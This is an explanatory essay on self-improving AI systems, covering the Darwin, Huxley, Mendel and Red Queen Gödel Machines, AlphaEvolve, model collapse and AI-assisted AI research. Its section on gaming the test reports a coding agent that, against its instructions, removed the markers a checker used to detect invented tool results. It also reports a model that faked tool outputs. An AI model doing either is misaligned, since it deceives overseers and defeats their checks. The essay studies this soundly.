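Suppose a checker program could correctly determine whether any given program sorts every list. Let *f* be a rule that runs the checker on a program *x*. If the checker accepts *x*, then *f*(*x*) is a program that prints nothing. If the checker rejects *x*, then *f*(*x*) is a bubble sort. By the recursion theorem, some program *e* does exactly what *f*(*e*) does. The checker must be wrong about *e*, because *e* prints nothing if the checker accepts it and sorts every list if the checker rejects it.

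The same argument works for "performs at least as well as the current machine", provided that some programs have this property and others don't. But it applies only to a judge that has to give the right answer about every program. Many successors are easy to prove better, and a designer can accept only those with such a proof. If the axioms are true, this designer will never accept a bad successor, but will inevitably reject some good ones.

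Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing proof with a test. They evaluate what a program does within a fixed number of steps, which is always decidable because anyone can run the program for that long and look.

### When a designer has to test

Even a Gödel machine finds its improvements by trial and error. Its searcher tries one proof-writing program after another in a fixed order, and its checker rejects the failures. The checker would be just as reliable if the searcher chose programs at random. Proof therefore replaces the testing of successors, but the designer still has to find candidates.

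Without a proof, the designer has to build or simulate the successor and see how it performs. If it passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests, the designer can be about 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 such cases, whereas a proof would cover every case. Designers can use both methods, for example by proving that a change to the sorting code can't affect the copying code and then testing whether the change makes sorting faster.

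According to Zhang and colleagues, the developers of practical self-improving AI systems have dropped Schmidhuber's requirement of proof and rely on statistical estimates or scores on outside tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is named after Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but tests its changes on benchmarks. A change needs no justification before it is tried, so a random change can be chosen over a carefully reasoned one if it scores higher.

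## Variation and selection in self-improving AI systems

Since 2025, several research groups have built AI systems that improve programs by trial and selection, and some of these systems work on their own code. Nearly all use the same loop. A language model, a neural network trained to continue text, reads a program and writes a change to it. A test scores the changed program, and an archive stores it with its score. The system then picks programs from the archive as parents for the next round. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the model's step as mutation and the test as the fitness function. Evolution through Large Models, a 2023 system, already used language models as "intelligent mutation operators", according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

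A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually draws one at random, so the same request can produce two different changes. Chance and information both play a part at every step of the loop:

| Step | What chance decides | What information guides it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a parent | Which program wins a weighted draw | Scores, and how many offspring a program already has |
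| Writing a change | Which of many plausible changes the model produces | What the model learned from existing code, error logs, earlier programs |
| Testing | Whether an erratic program happens to succeed | Tasks with known answers |

The model samples changes at random, but its knowledge makes some far more likely than others. An error log lets the model trace a weakness to its cause, as Turing wanted his experimenter to do. Such variation is clearly directed by Kronfeldner's standard.

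### An agent that rewrites its own code

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) applied the loop to a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. In each round, a second language model read the log of a task the parent agent had failed and proposed one improvement. The parent then wrote this improvement into a copy of its own code. A coding benchmark replaced the proof that Schmidhuber's original machine requires.

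The system could not change the language models, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. In von Neumann's terms, much of the constructor was part of the agent's surroundings, as it is for Avida's self-copying programs. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes a later version that can also edit the procedure it uses to propose improvements.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0 percent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects, compared with 20.0 percent for the first agent. On 50 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the same two agents scored 14.2 and 30.7 percent. The best agent probably did worse on the full benchmark because the system had picked it for the highest of many scores. With 50 tasks the standard error is about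 7 points, so part of its 38.0 percent was probably luck.

The useful changes included tools for viewing selected lines and replacing an exact piece of text, and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and picks the best. Some of the improvement carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model than the one used during the search, the first agent solved 19.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5 percent. But with the same model, the changes evolved on Polyglot raised the agent's score only from 35.6 to 36.8 percent.

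Only 51 percent of the new agents could still edit code. The others were sterile in von Neumann's sense, because an agent that can't edit code can't produce a successor. With so many failures, these changes would almost certainly not count as directed under Merlin's stricter standard. But each change was a whole new feature, so the failure rate isn't comparable with the rates for single random edits.

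The agents also seem to have become better at producing viable successors. In a run where the first agent wrote every change, only 26 of the 80 new agents (32.5 percent) could edit code, compared with 41 of 80 in the run where later agents also wrote changes.

### What the weaker variants contributed

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every agent that can still edit code, however low its score. It picks parents at random, with weights that depend on the share of tasks an agent solved, α, and its number of working children, *n*:

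weight = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−10(α − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 / (1 + *n*).

| Agent | Weight |
|---|---|
| Solved 50%, no children | 0.50 |
| Solved 50%, four children | 0.10 |
| Solved 30%, no children | 0.12 |
| Solved 20%, no children | 0.05 |

A mediocre agent that nobody has tried to improve can therefore be a likelier parent than a good agent with many children. Zhang, Hu and colleagues compared this rule with simpler ones:

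| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive did worst, but that result is poor evidence about the value of weak variants. That version always continued from its latest working agent, even when it was worse than the one before, so there was hardly any selection. The version that always picked the best agent is a fairer comparison, and it scored 8 to 10 points lower than the full system. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the gap there is probably not just luck.

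The lineage of the best SWE-bench agent includes two agents that scored lower than their parents. These drops resemble the harmful steps in Avida that later became useful. But nobody reran the search with those two steps blocked, as Covert did with harmful steps in Avida, and the scores are so noisy that the drops may not have been real.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested whether an agent's own score is a good guide to how well its descendants will do by comparing it with the best score those descendants later reached. The correlation was between 0.27 and 0.44 in the Darwin Gödel Machine and another self-improving system, so high-scoring agents often had disappointing descendants and weaker agents sometimes had better ones.

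The Huxley-Gödel Machine therefore scores a parent by the pooled results of the agent and all its descendants. If an agent solved 20 of 50 tasks and its two children solved 30 of 50 each, the family's score is 80 out of 150, or 53 percent, which ranks the agent above a childless one that solved 25 of 50. This measure correlated much better with later success (0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot), even after Wang and colleagues left out the branch with the best descendant to avoid circularity. Family size may still affect the comparison, because a large family has more chances to include one very good agent.

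With the same number of test runs, the new system's best agent scored 56.7 percent on 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine's scored 53.3 percent, a difference of two tasks. The reduction in computing time, from 1,231 processor-hours to 517, is more convincing. Some of it came from testing and modifying agents in parallel, and from stopping the tests of agents that started badly.

### Gaming the test, and changing it

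Selection keeps only the traits it tests for, as the Darwin Gödel Machine illustrates. Zhang, Hu and colleagues noticed that their language model sometimes claimed to have run a tool and reported invented results. They gave the system a new goal, to stop this. Their program put special markers around every real use of a tool. If a marker appeared in the model's ordinary text, the agent lost points because the model was imitating a tool instead of using one.

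One agent reached the perfect score of 2.0 after only two changes in its lineage. Against its instructions, it had removed the code that wrote the markers the checker looked for, so the checker could no longer detect when the model invented results. Another agent made changes that did address the problem, but scored 1.67. Selecting by score alone would therefore have favored the agent that cheated. Hiding the checker's code from the agents made such cheating less frequent but didn't prevent it.

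A test can also be too lenient from the start. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) found that an AI reviewer evolved against a fixed test accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. In their system, the evaluators evolve along with the agents they judge. One evaluator does all the grading for a period while rivals compete on a separate set of human verdicts or other known answers. A rival replaces it only if it does better on that set.

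To correct the reviewers' bias, the system collected AI-written papers that an outgoing reviewer had accepted and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates and still matched 80 percent of the real accept-or-reject decisions.

Old agents can become useful again when the evaluator changes. The system erases the scores that depended on the old evaluator but keeps the agents, and regrades their stored work as needed. Each new evaluator permanently changed the ranking of the archive, but the ranking hardly moved when Iacob and colleagues left the old scores in place. An agent that scored poorly under one evaluator could therefore become a parent under the next, but only if the system had kept it. In the paper-writing run, though, the best line of agents still ranked highest after the evaluator was replaced,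 so the new ranking was not simply random.

On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the system's best agent passed 82.1 percent of tasks not used in the search, compared with 75.0 percent for a similar system with a fixed test. This is good evidence that an additional, evolving judge can help, since the benchmark's own tests decided the final scores. In paper writing, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted an average of 40.5 percent of the best evolved writer's papers, compared with 21.8 percent for the fixed system's writer. But this average is weak evidence that the evolved writer's papers were good, because one reviewer accepted 5 percent of them and another accepted 86 percent.

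### Improving the systems that train the next model

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, applies the loop to programs other than its own code. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes the test. AlphaEvolve draws a parent and a few other programs from its archive and shows them, with their scores, to language models. A fast model produces many proposals, and a stronger, slower one occasionally produces better ones. Users can also have the system randomly vary the wording of its prompts to get more diverse proposals.

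Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in this setting since 1969.

Some of AlphaEvolve's improvements helped to train its own successors. According to Google Cloud, it sped up an important piece of code used to train Gemini, the model AlphaEvolve runs on, by 23 percent. This cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent, so that code must have taken up only about a twentieth of it. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule tasks in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources.

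The self-improvement loop is real but weak. If each new model cut training time by another 1 percent, it would take about 69 models to halve it. And a model that trains faster isn't necessarily better at finding the next reduction.

AlphaEvolve performed worse when parts of it were switched off, including the evolutionary archive, the background information in the prompt, the ability to change a whole file instead of one function, and the stronger language models. Without evolution, the model can't build on its earlier successes, so that version comes closest to repeated independent sampling. Its poorer results suggest that accumulated selection contributes something beyond the model's own knowledge.

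People still do much of the selecting by designing the test. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that mathematicians and other experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months finding hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring before the system reached valid solutions.

### Blind and informed changes at equal cost

An experimenter could measure what the model's knowledge contributes by comparing three methods on the same test with the same budget: making blind edits, asking a model for many independent solutions, and letting the model improve on earlier programs. Each experiment on these systems covers only part of this comparison, often with unequal budgets. A full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, cost about $22,000, while the versions without an archive or without self-modification cost about $10,000 each.

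AlphaEvolve and its predecessor FunSearch also differ in too many ways to show how much of the improvement comes from the language model's knowledge. FunSearch needed millions of proposals from small language models and got no benefit from larger ones, whereas AlphaEvolve needs only thousands and does better with stronger models. But FunSearch could only use tests that took less than 20 minutes on one processor, while AlphaEvolve can spend around 100 hours of computing on a single test, so the thousandfold drop in proposals does not imply an equal drop in computing.

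*CodeEvolve* (2025) tested an open-source system of the same kind on problems of packing circles into a square. The same model wrote every change, but only the versions that showed it other programs as inspiration beat AlphaEvolve's published result. On one of these problems, a simplified baseline needed more than twice as many tests to match the full system.

Information from outside the system can also help. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), a system that relied on the model's own knowledge raised its score on predicting molecular properties only from 0.791 to 0.797. When the system could also search the research literature, the score reached 0.815. Searching uses extra compute, so this too is not a comparison at equal compute.

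The best-matched comparison is between agents given less and more information before they edit themselves. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search but changes what the agent sees. Instead of the log of one failed task, the agent may see two tasks it attempted, or its own attempt at a task beside that of an agent from another line.

Suppose a failed task depends on ten parts of the agent's code, one of which is faulty. From that failure alone, the agent has a 1 in 10 chance of picking the faulty part. If a second task failed because of the same fault and shares only three of those parts with the first, the chance rises to 1 in 3. Even an agent that is worse overall can provide a useful comparison, so an archive of weaker variants provides evidence for finding faults as well as parents for new variants.

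Both systems started from the same agent and had 200 test runs and 24 changes, and each change used a similar amount of text from the language model:

| Benchmark sample | First agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |

In a simulation, the advantage disappeared when the extra evidence did not make a change more likely to correct a fault. This supports the explanation that the gain came from changes that were more likely to correct faults. The size of the gain is uncertain because Liu and colleagues could do only a few repeated runs. When they removed the comparison with other lines, the Polyglot score fell to 74.6 percent, below that of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses neither kind of comparison. Differences of a few points are probably noise.

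A simple calculation shows when informed changes are worth paying for. Suppose that a test costs *T* and a model charges *M* to write a change, while a blind edit costs practically nothing. If an informed change succeeds with probability *p* and a blind one with probability *q*, the expected cost of a success is (*M* + *T*) / *p* for the model and *T* / *q* for blind edits. The model is cheaper if

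*p* / *q* > 1 + *M* / *T*.

If the model charges $1 per change:

| Cost of a test | How much likelier to succeed an informed change must be |
|---|---|
| 1 cent | 101 times |
| $1 | 2 times |
| $100 | 1.01 times |

Blind edits might be more efficient for a short sorting program that takes almost no computation to test. Testing a coding agent takes far more, because the agent has to attempt dozens of tasks, each with many calls to a language model, so almost any knowledge that helps in choosing edits is worth using. Each new agent in the Darwin Gödel Machine cost about $275. Blind edits to its code would have saved the money spent on writing the changes, but not the money spent on testing them.

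The formula leaves out one possible advantage of blind edits. If a model never proposes a certain kind of change, *p* is zero for improvements of that kind, however many proposals it generates. Blind edits may still find them if they are only one or two small steps away. A designer could therefore add some blind edits to the model's proposals where testing takes few resources, but these experiments don't show how often that would help.

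### Decay without outside feedback

These systems improve because their tests supply information the model lacks. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang review evidence of what happens without that information. Huang and colleagues (2024) found that the language models of the time could not reliably correct their own reasoning errors without outside feedback, and often did worse after revising an answer. Gains also level off after a few rounds of Self-Refine, a method in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own work. A model that misjudges its first answer can easily misjudge the correction too.

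The decay can also build up over generations. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) described *model collapse*, in which each model trains on text that earlier models generated and the variety of the output shrinks. As in Muller's ratchet, chance losses can be permanent. Suppose one document in 1,000 is of some rare kind, and each model learns from 1,000 documents written by the previous one. The chance that the next training set contains none of the rare kind is 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 37 percent. If it contains none, a model that only imitates its training set will not produce that kind again.

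Mixing in real data lets lost kinds return. If 100 of the 1,000 documents in each generation come from the original source, a lost kind has about a 10 percent chance of reappearing each time. But Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) found that even a very small share of generated data can cause a form of collapse in which larger training sets stop improving the model.

Selection can remove some of the damage. If a system keeps only generated programs that pass a reliable test, errors don't accumulate in the same way, because the test adds information in each generation. The test can't bring back a kind of program that the model no longer generates, but an archive of old variants can, which is another reason to keep some that are not currently the best.

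These results concern systems with too little outside information, so they don't support a general rule that machines degenerate when they learn from machines. A good benchmark gives a coding agent more of that information, but Zhang, Yuan and Zhang point out that even the Darwin Gödel Machine depends on tests that people designed.

### AI research on AI

Companies that develop AI also use their models to help build the next ones, and this work goes far beyond any single evolutionary loop. The models' contribution is hard to measure. In May, METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and criticized its use of a survey about how staff worked with the company's models. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people struggle to judge such effects accurately.

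METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main reason is most likely that AI helps with the research.

If the estimate is right, it is much stronger evidence than AlphaEvolve's 1 percent saving in training time that machines help to make better successors. It also fits von Neumann's idea that a machine can contribute to something more capable than itself. But the models work with people and large amounts of computing equipment, so the estimate doesn't describe a machine that designs its successor alone. Faster progress on well-specified tasks also doesn't guarantee equally fast progress on tasks where success is hard to define.

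The estimate also doesn't isolate the role of random variation. When a model writes code, suggests experiments or finds the cause of a failure, its sampling introduces chance, but the results also depend on its knowledge and on earlier experiments. Someone measuring only the speed of progress couldn't tell whether the useful ideas came from lucky samples or from careful reasoning. Separating the two would require repeating the same research with the same tests and budget, changing only how the proposals are generated. That is hardly practical for a whole company's research, but it would be feasible for a small system like the Darwin Gödel Machine.
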